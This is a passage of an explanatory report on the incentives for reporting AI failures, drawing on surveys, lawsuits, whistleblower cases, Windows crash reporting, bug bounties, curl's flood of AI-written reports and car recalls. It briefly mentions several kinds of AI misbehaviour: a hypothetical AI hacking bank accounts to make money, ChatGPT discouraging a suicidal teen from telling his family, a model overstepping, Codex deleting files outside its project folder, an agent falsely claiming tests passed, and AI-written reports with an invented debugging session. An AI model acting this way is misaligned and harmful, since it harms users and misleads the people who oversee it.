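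In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, 76% of respondents had rated an answer with a thumbs up or down, and 29% had sent a written comment. The real shares were probably lower, because the researchers advertised on forums for active users and screened some participants by asking whether they had given feedback. Among 78 people who had not used any of ChatGPT's feedback features, 35% said they didn't know about them, which was the most common reason.

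Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people about why they give chatbots so little feedback. When an answer was bad, they often reworded the request, started a new conversation, tried another model or did the work themselves. Some found it hard to explain what was wrong. The interviews were mostly about correcting a chatbot in the middle of a task. The same obstacles probably apply even more to reports, because a report doesn't help with the current task, while rewording a request may solve the user's problem in seconds.

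Companies also make reporting harder than it has to be. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, worked with eBay to inspect 40 popular products with generative AI features. Eight had no way to give feedback on those features, and the others often had no explanation of how giving it would benefit users. The researchers then had 13 eBay users try a new reporting tool, and some doubted that anyone would read their reports or fix the problems. Internet Matters, a British online-safety organisation, found similar doubts among children, four in ten of whom agreed that online platforms don't respond to reports or take too long.

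The eBay users readily clicked on a thumb to report an unhelpful answer. But when they had to report something more serious, such as a potentially harmful answer, some skipped the thumbs and searched the menus for another way to report it. In the products that Frik and colleagues inspected, reporting a legal problem also usually took more steps than reporting other problems. Reporting may therefore take the most effort for the most serious failures.

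*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that even among AI researchers, many did not know about the ones OpenAI and Anthropic offer. The systems required between four and about 20 answers, and only three allowed anonymous reports. Someone who finds a flaw in several companies' models may have to fill in a different form for each company. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that the two public AI incident databases it examined offered no incentive to report.

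Some users have nothing they want to report. Most of the AI users whom Li, Bickersteth and colleagues surveyed did not recall a negative experience with generative AI. Yet in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), 70% of the 1,503 Americans surveyed said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Many people seem to expect mistakes without remembering them as bad experiences. Respondents disliked general warnings about mistakes but reacted better to guidance on checking the output and giving feedback. A product could easily show this guidance next to an answer, which would also help users who do not know that they can report failures.

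### Blame, fear and an audience

People who blame themselves for a failure have no reason to report it, and those who think they asked badly will ask again instead. The security company F-Secure (2026) surveyed 1,500 chatbot users in the United States and Britain, and 89.5% felt that checking the answers was at least partly their own responsibility. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), people who saw examples of AI misbehaviour often blamed the human involved, and those who knew more about AI frequently pointed to poor prompting.

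The type of failure probably affects who gets blamed. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They gave the AI an average blame score of 78 and the user 45. Users may therefore blame themselves when an AI writes a poor summary but not when it commits a crime. But both studies asked people to judge somebody else, and people may judge their own mistakes differently.

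Others may fear losing access to a service. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) quotes a social media post by a worker whom an AI tool had apparently flagged for cheating on a data-labelling task. The worker suspected that the tool had misread their eye movements and emailed the company to explain, but the company would not reactivate the account. Someone who still has such an account and needs the income may not want to draw attention to themselves by reporting a failure. A report can also reveal a private conversation, which is a particular problem for people who asked about their health or broke the service's rules.

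Anger and public credit both encourage people to report failures. An angry user may report one even when doing so isn't worth their time. The reporting tool *WeAudit* (2025) uses social motives by showing people which harms other users have reported and which ones those users have neglected.

Posting about a failure on social media combines several of these motives. It takes little time, may bring sympathy or fame, and can put more pressure on the company than a form. But its value depends on the user's audience. Shumer's post about his lost files was likely to reach OpenAI, while the same post from someone with 50 followers would probably have gone unnoticed. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) points out that social media favours problems that can go viral, such as ChatGPT's sycophancy. A screenshot of absurd flattery is more likely to spread than one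 of a slightly wrong medicine dose, because it is funny. Most users may not post at all. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, 80% did not mention sharing feedback about ChatGPT anywhere else.

### Why deployers may stay quiet

A deployer often has more reason to report a failure than any of its customers. Suppose a flaw in a credit model costs a bank $100,000 a year, and the bank is important enough to the model's developer that a report has a 50% chance of getting the flaw fixed. The expected benefit is $50,000 in the first year alone, far more than the few thousand dollars of staff time needed to report it. However, the report may help rejected applicants sue. If it adds a 5% chance of $4 million in claims, the expected cost rises by $200,000, and the bank does better to keep quiet.

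Contracts and confidentiality can also make failures harder to report. Some software contracts forbid customers to publish test results, and a hospital cannot simply post a patient's scan. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collected reports of AI systems' misbehaviour from the social network X, suggests that professional developers at companies may be unable or unwilling to share transcripts because of confidentiality. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens, partly because companies that keep quiet about failures are hard to study.

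A deployer can also complain to its supplier privately. This may get the flaw fixed, but other deployers and the people affected will not learn about it. If the supplier does not respond, the deployer can switch to another. It then no longer benefits from a fix to the old product, so it has no reason to spend time on a detailed report. The developer knows it has lost a customer but may not know why, and other hospitals or banks keep using the same model.

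One solution is to make reporting safer. A proposal for India's telecoms industry, *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), would protect companies from liability for reports made in good faith, hide the identity of those who report, and reward them with access to anonymised data from the whole industry. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly predicts that reporting will work better when those who report share an interest in reducing the risk, or when the law protects them from penalties. This protection should be limited, because if a hospital could escape all liability by reporting a faulty tool, patients might lose their compensation and the hospital would have less reason to check the tool before using it.

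### What developers gain and lose by involving users

Developers have good reason to look for failures, since a fault they find early harms fewer customers. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners from nine technology companies. All had involved users in searching AI products for biased or harmful behaviour, for example through focus groups, paid online tasks or reporting features.

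The practitioners wanted to learn how people experienced a failure and to find problems that their own teams could not see. One worked with images from around the world and said the team could never know all the languages and local signs in them. Five of the 12 also quoted users to win arguments inside the company. One had found that users' bad experiences worried business managers, but numbers and graphs about bias did not. Three had taken up this work on their own initiative, although it was not part of their job.

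But six worried about bad publicity. At one company, users had tried to make a model do the worst thing possible, then turned the result into a story for social media instead of reporting it. Managers there also feared revealing the model's weaknesses to competitors. Another company had started involving users only after public pressure, and its practitioner still worried that users' reports might damage the company's reputation.

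Eight practitioners said that companies would respond to some users before others. One expected the business team to favour researchers from a major institute over a single user at a community college, and put this down to "yelling power". Another said that data scientists demanded large-scale evidence before they would approve research with a marginalised community, but the company had none because it had never treated those people as users. People whom a company considers unimportant are therefore less likely to get a fix and have less reason to report failures, which leaves the company with even less evidence about them.

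All 12 interviewees worked in the United States, most worked for large companies, and all cared strongly about the problem, so other companies probably do less to involve users. The researchers also had difficulty recruiting people, partly because interviewees might have to admit flaws that their company had kept private. Deng and colleagues suggest an arrangement borrowed from security research, in which users give the company a fixed time to repair a flaw before they publish it.

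### The risk that outsiders will find out

Once a developer knows of a flaw, it has to decide whether to disclose it. Let *D* be the net cost of disclosure, such as lost sales minus any gain in trust. Let *K* be the cost to the company if it stays silent and outsiders expose the flaw, and *q* the chance that they do. A company that considers only its own interests will disclose the flaw if

q × K > D

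If disclosure costs $10 million and exposure would cost $40 million, the company will disclose only if the chance of exposure is above 25%. The expected cost of silence is $2 million if that chance is 5% and $16 million if it is 40%.

Outsiders are much more likely to find out about deleted folders than about a small difference in how a model treats two groups or about a fault that appears only in server logs. Companies therefore have the least reason to disclose the failures that users are least able to find themselves.

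External auditors could raise the chance of exposure if they can see a company's internal evidence. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Their effect will depend on what they may examine and whom they may tell.

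### Lawsuits over chatbot harms

Lawsuits can make exposure of a failure more likely and more costly. The AI Incident Database lists wrongful-death suits against OpenAI by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, and by the parents of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon, whose case dates from 2026. The parents of the boy in Lebanon allege that ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal thinking and failed to intervene. In the Raine case, transcripts reportedly show that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged the teenager from telling his family. The user in such a case may be unable to report the failure, so the evidence may come out only when relatives read the conversations.

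Liability gives a company a financial reason to prevent failures. If a flaw has a 30% chance of leading to $10 million in damages, the company should be willing to spend up to $3 million to remove that risk. Possible compensation also gives families a reason to keep transcripts and pursue a complaint, and a court can order the company to hand over internal documents.

But those documents also give companies a reason to be careful about what they write down. An engineer's memo describing a flaw may help a family prove that the company knew about it. A company that finds a flaw and does not fix it may be worse off in court than one that never looked, although a court can also hold a company responsible for what it should have known. Liability therefore encourages a company to look for failures if it expects to fix them, but may discourage it from looking otherwise.

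American courts generally do not accept a later repair as proof of negligence, so that companies are not afraid to make products safer after an accident. Many courts do not extend this protection to a company's internal report on what went wrong. A developer may therefore feel safer changing its model than explaining the change. That would help future users, but researchers and competitors would have to discover the same flaw themselves. Settlements that keep the evidence confidential can have a similar effect. It is too early to tell whether the lawsuits over chatbots have made companies more open or more guarded.

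### Employees who disagree with the company

An employee may want the public to know about a failure that the company wants to keep quiet. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after media coverage. Even a 10% chance of losing $2 million is an expected loss of $200,000, and few employees would accept that to give a warning that might change nothing.

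Whistleblower protection makes reporting less risky by forbidding companies to punish employees who report certain problems. But ordinary whistleblower laws mainly cover illegal activity, and an AI system can be dangerous without breaking any law. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, complained in an open letter that these laws did not cover the risks they feared.

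Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Some whistleblower laws help employees by requiring the employer to prove it would have dismissed them anyway, once they show that a report contributed to their dismissal. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that later firings at OpenAI show the danger of self-regulation. Koch is not a neutral observer, because he helps AI whistleblowers speak out, but retaliation is hard to prove regardless of who is right about any one dismissal.

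California's 2025 law on frontier AI contains special protections for whistleblowers, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed them to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who comes across a danger while doing other work may not qualify. The protections also do little for someone who wants to reveal an ordinary failure, such as a chatbot that gives worse advice in some languages.

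Legal protection does not make a company act on an employee's warning, and it cannot guarantee that another AI company will hire that employee. Users' reports can help by giving employees a safer way to disagree with a manager. The practitioners who quoted users to their colleagues could present a failure as the customers' complaint instead of their own.

### Does openness already pay?

Perhaps companies already have enough reason to be open. Aaronson and Moreno (2026), in *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, suggest that firms with stronger commitments to their users may gain an advantage with regulators and safety-conscious customers. If this advantage is large enough, a company gains more than it loses by disclosing its failures, even if nobody could expose it.

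Some evidence supports this. The eBay users who tried a reporting tool designed for AI features became more confident that the company paid attention to their opinions. OpenAI also chose to publish its finding that GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped more often than its predecessor, though outsiders could hardly have discovered this themselves.

However, customers can reward openness only if they can tell it apart from poor quality. Suppose two companies' models fail equally often, but one company publishes 100 failures and the other publishes none. A customer with no other information may well choose the one that published none. Companies can also lose customers who notice failures. One participant in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* said they would have gone to another model. This gives companies a reason to hide failures as well as to fix them. Customers cannot rely on general promises either, since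 Aaronson and Moreno find that many firms claim to respond to users' concerns but struggle to do so in practice.

The timing of companies' disclosures also fits the less optimistic view. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their mistakes after users had complained in public, when staying silent would have hurt them. Companies probably gain a competitive advantage from explaining a failure that everyone already knows about, but much less from revealing one that nobody has noticed. Large deployers could strengthen the incentive to disclose by testing models themselves and asking suppliers for their failure records before signing a contract. An individual who pays $20 a month for a chatbot has neither the data nor the bargaining power to do this.

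## What software bug reporting shows

Long before chatbots existed, software users had little reason to report failures. In 1999 Microsoft began collecting reports generated by the crashing computers, so users only had to agree to send them.

### How Windows reports its own crashes

By then, tens of millions of computers ran Windows and Office, and Microsoft's programmers could no longer sort error reports by hand. *Debugging in the (Very) Large*, by the builders of Windows Error Reporting, describes how the new system handled a crash:

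1. Windows recorded which program had failed and where in its code it had stopped.
2. It turned these details into a label, which assigned the crash to a *bucket*, a group of crashes that probably had the same cause.
3. If the user agreed, the computer sent the label, and Microsoft's server added one to the bucket's count. Most reports contained nothing more.
4. If programmers needed more evidence, the system requested it from computers that had the same crash later. It began with a small extract of the program's memory and went on to full memory, log files or settings only if necessary.
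5. If Microsoft knew of a remedy for that bucket, the user received a link to it.

The last step gave users a reason to take part. The system directed users to an update or a workaround after 47% of reported crashes in the kernel, the core of Windows. By comparison, few ChatGPT users in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey had heard back from OpenAI.

A program may crash somewhere other than where the bug is. For example, a function that copies data may crash because another part of the program gave it a wrong address. When Microsoft had a memory extract from a crash, its servers therefore gave each function that might have caused it a priority from 0 to 5, with 0 for copying functions. They attributed the crash to the function with the highest priority.

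Programmers learned about a bucket only after it had collected enough crashes, and they usually started with the buckets that had the most. In a trial version of Office 2010, the top 20 bugs accounted for 30–50% of all error reports, so fixing a few bugs could help many people.

Programmers also used the counts to find causes that they could not have found from any single crash. They noticed that 96% of the computers with one kind of crash ran the same driver, a program that lets Windows use a piece of hardware. Far fewer than 96% of all computers had that driver, so Microsoft contacted the company that made it, which found a bug. In 2007 a processor maker already knew about a fault in its chips, but it learned how often the fault caused crashes only from Microsoft's data. Two days after the company released a fix, the number of reports had fallen to a fifth of its peak.

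Across seven Microsoft products, programmers were 4.5 to 5.1 times more likely to fix a bug the system reported than one a person reported. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* attributes this difference to the evidence, because automatic reports record the program's internal state while people describe symptoms. This is plausible, since AI systems that diagnose failed agent runs also do much better with the full trace than with the outputs alone.

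However, the system's developers made this comparison themselves, and the two kinds of report did not cover the same bugs. Automatic reports mostly concern crashes and similar errors, which nearly always mean something is broken, while people also report misunderstandings and request features. The system also alerts programmers only when many computers have the same problem. A fairer test would give programmers the same bugs in both forms.

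The grouping also made mistakes. In the Office trial, the system may have put as many as 37% of reports in the wrong bucket because it split one bug across several. In 2008 it misplaced up to 14% of kernel crashes because it put different bugs together. Microsoft's *Microspeak* (2020) explains how splitting can hide a serious bug. If the label includes something that changes every time, such as the time of day, a bug that occurs tens of thousands of times a day can create tens of thousands of buckets with one crash each, too few in any bucket to alert a programmer.

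### What people put in their reports

Windows cannot detect that a menu closed when the user wanted it to stay open, so developers need people to report that kind of failure. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has long let anyone do so in a public database. Ko and Chilana (2010), in *user feedback in software evolution*, analysed 496,766 reports from that database, covering 15 years and excluding only private security patches.

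A group made up mostly of non-developers wrote 54% of the reports. Mozilla's developers fixed only 13% of these, closed 42% as duplicates, and closed another 38% as incomplete, invalid or not reproducible. In a sample from this last group, about a third described problems that a recent version had already solved. The rest mostly came from unusual settings on the user's own computer.

Half of the fixed reports came from about 8,000 people, or 6% of the non-developers who had reported something. These people had learned over several years how to write a useful report, and were most active before a new version came out. Ko and Chilana compare them to the testers companies invite to try unfinished software. Most of the others contributed only once.

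The duplicates usually described real problems but often arrived too late to help. Of the non-developers' duplicates, 73% concerned something that Mozilla fixed, and two-thirds of those duplicates came after someone had already attached a fix to the original report. They took little effort to handle, since developers closed 88 of 100 sampled duplicates on the day they arrived. Sometimes they helped, because a problem that many people reported was more likely to get fixed.

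Ko and Chilana also classified 1,000 reports by the expectation that the software had failed to meet, such as that it wouldn't crash, would follow industry standards or would keep doing what an earlier version did. Developers were least likely to fix a problem if the complaint rested on one person's own expectations or on a comparison with a similar program. One user asked why the bookmarks menu closed every time they sorted it, and another said that a slideshow fitted the window in Internet Explorer but not in Firefox. Developers were more likely to fix a problem if the report appealed to what Firefox users in general expected. These categories are somewhat rough, because people who classified the same reports agreed only about 75% of the time.

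Some reporters thought developers were asking too much of them. One user had spent a long time working out which messages caused an error, and was annoyed when this was not enough. The user said they were a nursing student, not a programmer, and asked, "Do you do your own x-rays before going to the doctor?"

Zimmermann, Premraj and colleagues (2010), in *What Makes a Good Bug Report?*, found that the student's problem was common even among experienced reporters. They surveyed developers of Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla software, along with people who had each reported at least 25 bugs in one of these projects, and received 466 responses. Developers most wanted three things:

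- steps that reproduce the failure
- a *stack trace*, which lists the functions that were running when the program failed
- a test case, a small example that makes the failure happen again

Most reporters described the steps to reproduce the bug, but few supplied a stack trace or a test case. Zimmermann and colleagues ranked the kinds of information by how important developers found them and by how often reporters provided them. The correlation between the two rankings was close to zero, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. But reporters' guesses about what developers needed most had a correlation of 0.84 with the developers' own ranking, so reporters knew what to send but found it hard to produce. *The significance of bug report elements*, a later survey of 305 developers, found much the same priorities.

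Instructions on writing better reports would therefore not have helped these reporters much. A tool that recorded the user's actions and attached them to the report would have helped more, and Zimmermann and colleagues recommend building such tools into reporting systems. People who report only once may also not know what developers need, so the results may not apply to them.

Mozilla also collects crash reports automatically, but *The Impact of Automatic Crash Reports on Bug Triaging and Development* (Ahmed, Mohan and Jensen, 2014) found that fewer than 0.00009% of them, or less than one in a million, ended up in a bug report. Most of the others may still have been useful, since thousands of crashes can have the same cause and each report helps show how often it occurs. But the figure shows that developers could do little with crash reports without software to group them. Ahmed and colleagues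 also raise the possibility that people stop writing reports themselves once they know that their computer sends one. If so, Mozilla could learn less about problems that don't cause crashes, such as those with its menus, even as it learns more about crashes.

### Paying people to look for flaws

Ordinary users seldom run into security flaws, because most cause no trouble until somebody tries to exploit them. Many companies and open-source projects therefore offer *bug bounties*, which pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. Google paid a record $17.1 million in 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* puts Google's largest single reward at $605,000, for a major flaw in Android.

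A large reward can make reporting worthwhile even for a skilled person who does not use the product and would gain nothing from a fix. It also attracts guesses, because an invalid report costs the sender almost nothing and takes up the recipient's time. Elastic, a software company with its own bounty, estimates that a senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report. The time needed to find one real flaw is

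hours per real flaw = hours per report ÷ share of reports that are valid

If an engineer spends 45 minutes on each report, finding one real flaw takes five hours when 15% of reports are valid and 15 hours when 5% are. For years, the effort needed to write a convincing report limited the number of bad ones, but language models then made convincing reports very easy to write.

### How AI changed the reports

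The best-documented case is curl, a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet, with more than 20 billion installations. In May 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that the project had never received a valid security report made with AI help (reproduced in Willison, 2025). In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) writes that by October 2026 curl had received hundreds of reports within a few months, all of which involved AI and were typically correct.

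| Period | Bounty | Reports to curl | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Yes | Starting level | About 15% confirmed as vulnerabilities |
| 2025 | Yes | At least twice as many | Many fabricated |
| March–April 2026 | No | About twice as many as in 2025 | 15–16% confirmed |
| October 2026 | No | About ten a day in the busiest week described | Accurate but long |

In slides from early 2026, Stenberg estimated that 30–70% of submissions were "AI slop". One such report, which he describes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), claimed a crash that did not happen, in a function that did not exist, and included an invented debugging session as proof.

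Stenberg first tried to discourage fabricated reports while keeping the bounty. He required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but LWN recounts that people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* reports that the project stopped offering money at the end of January 2026 because its developers believed rewards encouraged abuse.

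The number of reports fell at first, although some fabricated ones still arrived, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 12 February 2026. In March, curl returned to HackerOne, the reporting platform it had left a month earlier, but without rewards. Fabricated reports almost disappeared, while the overall rate of reports rose to about twice that of 2025, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026).

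Ending payment may have driven away people who were guessing, but AI models also improved during these months and the project changed platforms twice, so the case cannot show how much of the improvement in reports came from ending payment. It does show that reports no longer depend on payment, since public credit can be enough when a model does most of the work of finding a flaw.

Other programmes had similar trouble. Computing reports that submissions to Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, more than quadrupled within three weeks in March 2026, and that most were false or low-quality. The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for reports of flaws in open-source software, stopped taking submissions at the end of that month. Nextcloud, a maker of file-sharing software, suspended its bounty payments, according to heise's *Due to AI*. On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source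 products and said that the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs*).

Much of the apparent contradiction between Google's experience and Stenberg's may come from what counts as invalid. About 85% of the reports curl received in spring 2026 did not describe a vulnerability either, though many described an ordinary bug. Google had also complained in March about reports of real coding mistakes in places where they could do no harm. On HackerOne, submissions rose 76% in a year, while the share the platform confirmed as exploitable stayed at about 25%. HackerOne makes its money from bounty programmes, but if its figures are right, the number of exploitable flaws reported also rose by about 76%.

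### What AI finds and what users find

Developers can also have AI search their code directly. In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks important open-source projects, sent curl a list of 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the results of the team's review:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
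| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the scanner's 45 findings, 41 described a real problem, but the scanner greatly overestimated how many threatened security. Making the change suggested in the one completely wrong finding would have created the vulnerability it described. Curl had also recently become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability, which lowered the number of findings that qualified.

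Most of the 45 findings were minor, but Anthropic's scanner had already found a much more serious flaw, which an Anthropic employee reported on 15 September. It could let a malicious server run its own commands on a user's computer. Stenberg calls it one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, although an attack would have been very hard to carry out. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

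Stenberg observes that AI tends to find problems that no user has ever had. Users report unexpected behavior they met while using curl for ordinary tasks, whereas AI tools try combinations of settings that hardly anyone would use. The two kinds of report therefore overlap less than one would expect from their numbers, and a project that relied only on AI reports could spend its time on bugs that affect nobody. However, an attacker may look for those combinations.

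AI has also removed one of the obstacles Zimmermann and colleagues identified. An example that reliably triggers the bug used to be among the hardest parts of a report to produce, and a reporter can now get one with a prompt or two. But these AI-assisted reports run to hundreds of lines and often repeat themselves. In Stenberg's experience, they rarely include a usable fix, and assessing each report takes hours or days.

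Curl's small team could not keep up. In May 2026 it was receiving more than one report a day, and Stenberg wrote that his wife had become worried about his working hours, in a post quoted by Willison (2026). The project accepted no vulnerability reports in July. In October, about ten a day arrived for a time, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026. Even at Elastic's lower estimate of 30 minutes each, assessing them would take five hours a day. Curl now asks people to report less serious vulnerabilities in public, so that outsiders can help sort them. The most serious reports stay private because attackers can read the public ones too.

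The same backlog is growing elsewhere. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to find flaws in important software, had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). HackerOne reports that companies' repair work improved by only 19% in a year, far less than the growth in submissions. In the formula for the chance of a repair, AI has raised the first three factors (noticing, diagnosing and reporting) but lowered the fourth (triage). For example, a team that can assess 20 reports a week can assess only a quarter of them if 80 arrive.

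Automatic checks that do not depend on a model's opinion can help with triage. The security company XBOW built an AI tool that reported 285 vulnerabilities and reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking. According to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, the company credits its success to confirming each finding with ordinary software instead of a language model. For example, if a tool reports that it can read a protected file, a program can test whether it obtained the contents.

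### Why a wrong answer is harder to capture than a crash

Windows can report crashes automatically because it can detect when a program stops, and the same bug usually stops the program at the same place in the code on different computers. When an AI model gives a confident wrong answer, the software runs normally from start to finish, so there is no crash to detect. Much the same calculations take place whether the answer is right or wrong, and no single line of code causes the error. One flaw in a model could produce a wrong medicine dose in one conversation and an invented court ruling in another.

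Some AI failures are closer to crashes. Software can detect that an agent has repeated the same command 50 times, deleted a file outside its project folder or claimed that a test passed when the log shows that it failed. Developers could capture these failures in much the same way as Microsoft captures crashes:

| Part of the system | For a Windows crash | For an AI failure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
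| Trigger | The program stops | A forbidden action, a conflict with the log or a user's objection | Wrong answers that nobody questions |
| Label | Place in the code | Model version, tool, action and rule broken | One flaw can take many forms |
| First report | The label | The label, without any text | The label may reveal the topic |
| Further evidence | Memory and settings | Trace, instructions and permissions | The trace contains private text |
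| Remedy | Link to an update | A warning, safer settings or a corrected answer | Finding the people affected |

Such a system could have helped with the Codex deletions. A label might have recorded the model version, a deletion outside the project folder, a changed $HOME setting, full access and no sandbox. It would have contained no file names or text written by the user. After a few dozen deletions, OpenAI could have seen what the cases had in common without waiting for an investor to complain publicly. It could then have asked a few affected users for their full traces and warned others before they started a cleanup with the same settings.

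Grouping could also make a mediocre detector much more useful. In the earlier example, a detector scans a billion uses and finds 100 cases of a rare failure among about 100,000 false alarms. If the false alarms are spread evenly over 10,000 buckets, each bucket contains about ten, and hardly any contain more than 25. A bucket that held all 100 real failures would be easy to spot. Staff could check five cases from each of the 100 fullest buckets, which is 500 cases instead of 100,000.

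This works only if the real failures share a label and the false alarms do not. A detector that regularly mistakes sarcasm for an error would fill a bucket with false alarms, though staff would probably recognise these after reading a few. The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If a language model writes a slightly different label for each failure, the 100 real cases end up in 100 buckets, much like Windows crashes whose labels include the time of day.

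When a wrong answer breaks no rule, the best trigger for a report is often a person who knows the subject. A developer could let the user click on the wrong sentence and, if the user agrees, have the software attach the trace, model version and settings. The developer would then get the judgement they lack from the user, along with the evidence that Zimmermann and colleagues found hardest for people to supply. The nursing student could have reported the error without isolating its cause.

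Even so, many complaints about chatbots rest on what one person wanted from an answer, and Mozilla's developers seldom fixed that kind of problem. Counting similar complaints could show that the expectation is widely shared, but one user or one malfunctioning agent can inflate the counts by sending many reports. Microsoft once received 27,000 error reports from a single computer.

Bug bounties carry over less well to AI, because a company must decide which reports deserve payment. That is fairly easy when a flaw lets an attacker steal data, but much harder when a chatbot gives unbalanced advice. In its first year of paying for flaws in generative AI products, Google received over 140 reports, and its teams acted on about one in six, according to its *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. A later version of the programme excludes problems with the content of answers and sends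 them to the products' own feedback tools, according to OffSeq's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Users are therefore not paid for reporting the ordinary failures that most of them encounter.

### The privacy objection

The most serious objection to automatic capture is that the evidence of an AI failure is often private text. A crash report can also contain personal information, since a program's memory may include part of a letter. Microsoft asked for consent with "no" as the default, removed serial numbers and collected as little as possible of the memory where documents are likely to be. It usually didn't need the letter, because the bug was in the code. But a developer who wants to know why a chatbot gave a patient bad advice may need to read what the patient wrote about their illness.

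A chatbot's developer often already has the conversation on its servers, so the dispute is mainly about who may read it and for what purpose. The privacy rules that hindered Anthropic's engineers in August 2025 also protected everyone whose conversations contained no failure. A hospital that runs an AI tool on its own computers has to decide whether to send the developer a trace at all, because doing so means passing on a patient's records.

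Asking for consent protects users but distorts the evidence. Suppose a model gives 1,000 bad answers about programming and 1,000 about health. If half of the programmers agree to share their conversations but only 5% of the people with health questions do, the developer receives 500 reports about programming and 50 about health. A team that starts with the most-reported failures would work on programming, although the health failures are just as common and probably more harmful.

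The developer could reduce this distortion by asking separately for permission to count a failure and permission to read the conversation. More people would probably agree to the first. A label such as "wrong advice, medicines" is still sensitive if linked to a name, so the developer should store it without one. But then the developer cannot tell whom to warn when it discovers the advice was dangerous. Windows avoids part of this problem by offering the remedy when the computer reports the crash. An AI product could keep the label on the user's device and regularly download a list of known failures. The device could then find a match and show a warning without revealing the user's identity to the developer.

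## What product recalls show

An AI developer that stores failure reports without names may not know whom to warn about a dangerous flaw. American carmakers can look up most of their customers, and they must by law write to every registered owner of a car with a known safety defect. Even so, carmakers can take years to recognise a defect, and about a third of recalled cars go unrepaired.

### How a car recall starts

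The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for road safety, oversees car recalls. GAO's *NHTSA Has Options to Improve the Safety Defect Recall Process* (2011), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how the carmaker and the agency can each find a defect. The carmaker studies its warranty claims, injury reports and customer complaints. NHTSA studies complaints that owners send it directly, recalls in other countries, and data that carmakers must supply every quarter. A recall then usually goes like this:

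1. The carmaker decides that a defect creates an unreasonable safety risk, sometimes after pressure from NHTSA.
2. It notifies NHTSA within five working days. Its recall report describes the defect and the events that led to the decision.
3. It writes to the owners, normally within 60 days.
4. Dealers repair the cars free of charge.
5. The carmaker tells NHTSA how many cars the dealers have repaired, and NHTSA can make it write to owners again.

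A company that misses the five-day deadline can face a fine, according to GAO's *Opportunities to Improve Repair Rates for Recalled Vehicles* (2024). NHTSA can also order a recall, but by 2011 it had done so only seven times since its creation in 1970. It usually investigates and then persuades the carmaker to act, and it calls the result an "influenced" recall. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) gives totals for 2005 to 2025, including tyres, child seats and other equipment:

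| Type of recall | Recalls | Units affected | Average units per recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenced by NHTSA | 2,301 | 323.6 million | 140,600 |
| Not influenced | 14,630 | 408.7 million | 27,900 |
| All | 16,931 | 732.3 million | 43,300 |

NHTSA influenced only 14% of the recalls, but these covered 44% of the units. Neither figure measures the effect of owners' complaints. NHTSA may start an investigation because of a carmaker's own data or a recall abroad, and 565 of the influenced recalls were for breaches of a safety standard, which the agency can find by testing new cars itself. A recall also counts as uninfluenced if a complaint persuades the carmaker to act before NHTSA gets involved.

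Defective airbags from one supplier, Takata, also raise the total. They caused 27 deaths and over 400 injuries in the United States, and the resulting recalls grew to 67 million airbags across 19 manufacturers. In 2015 and 2016, when the Takata recalls peaked, influenced recalls covered 109 million units. Excluding those two years lowers NHTSA's share of units from 44% to 38% and the average influenced recall to about 101,600 units, which is still more than three times the average for the rest. This correction is crude, because those years included other recalls and the Takata recalls continued afterwards.

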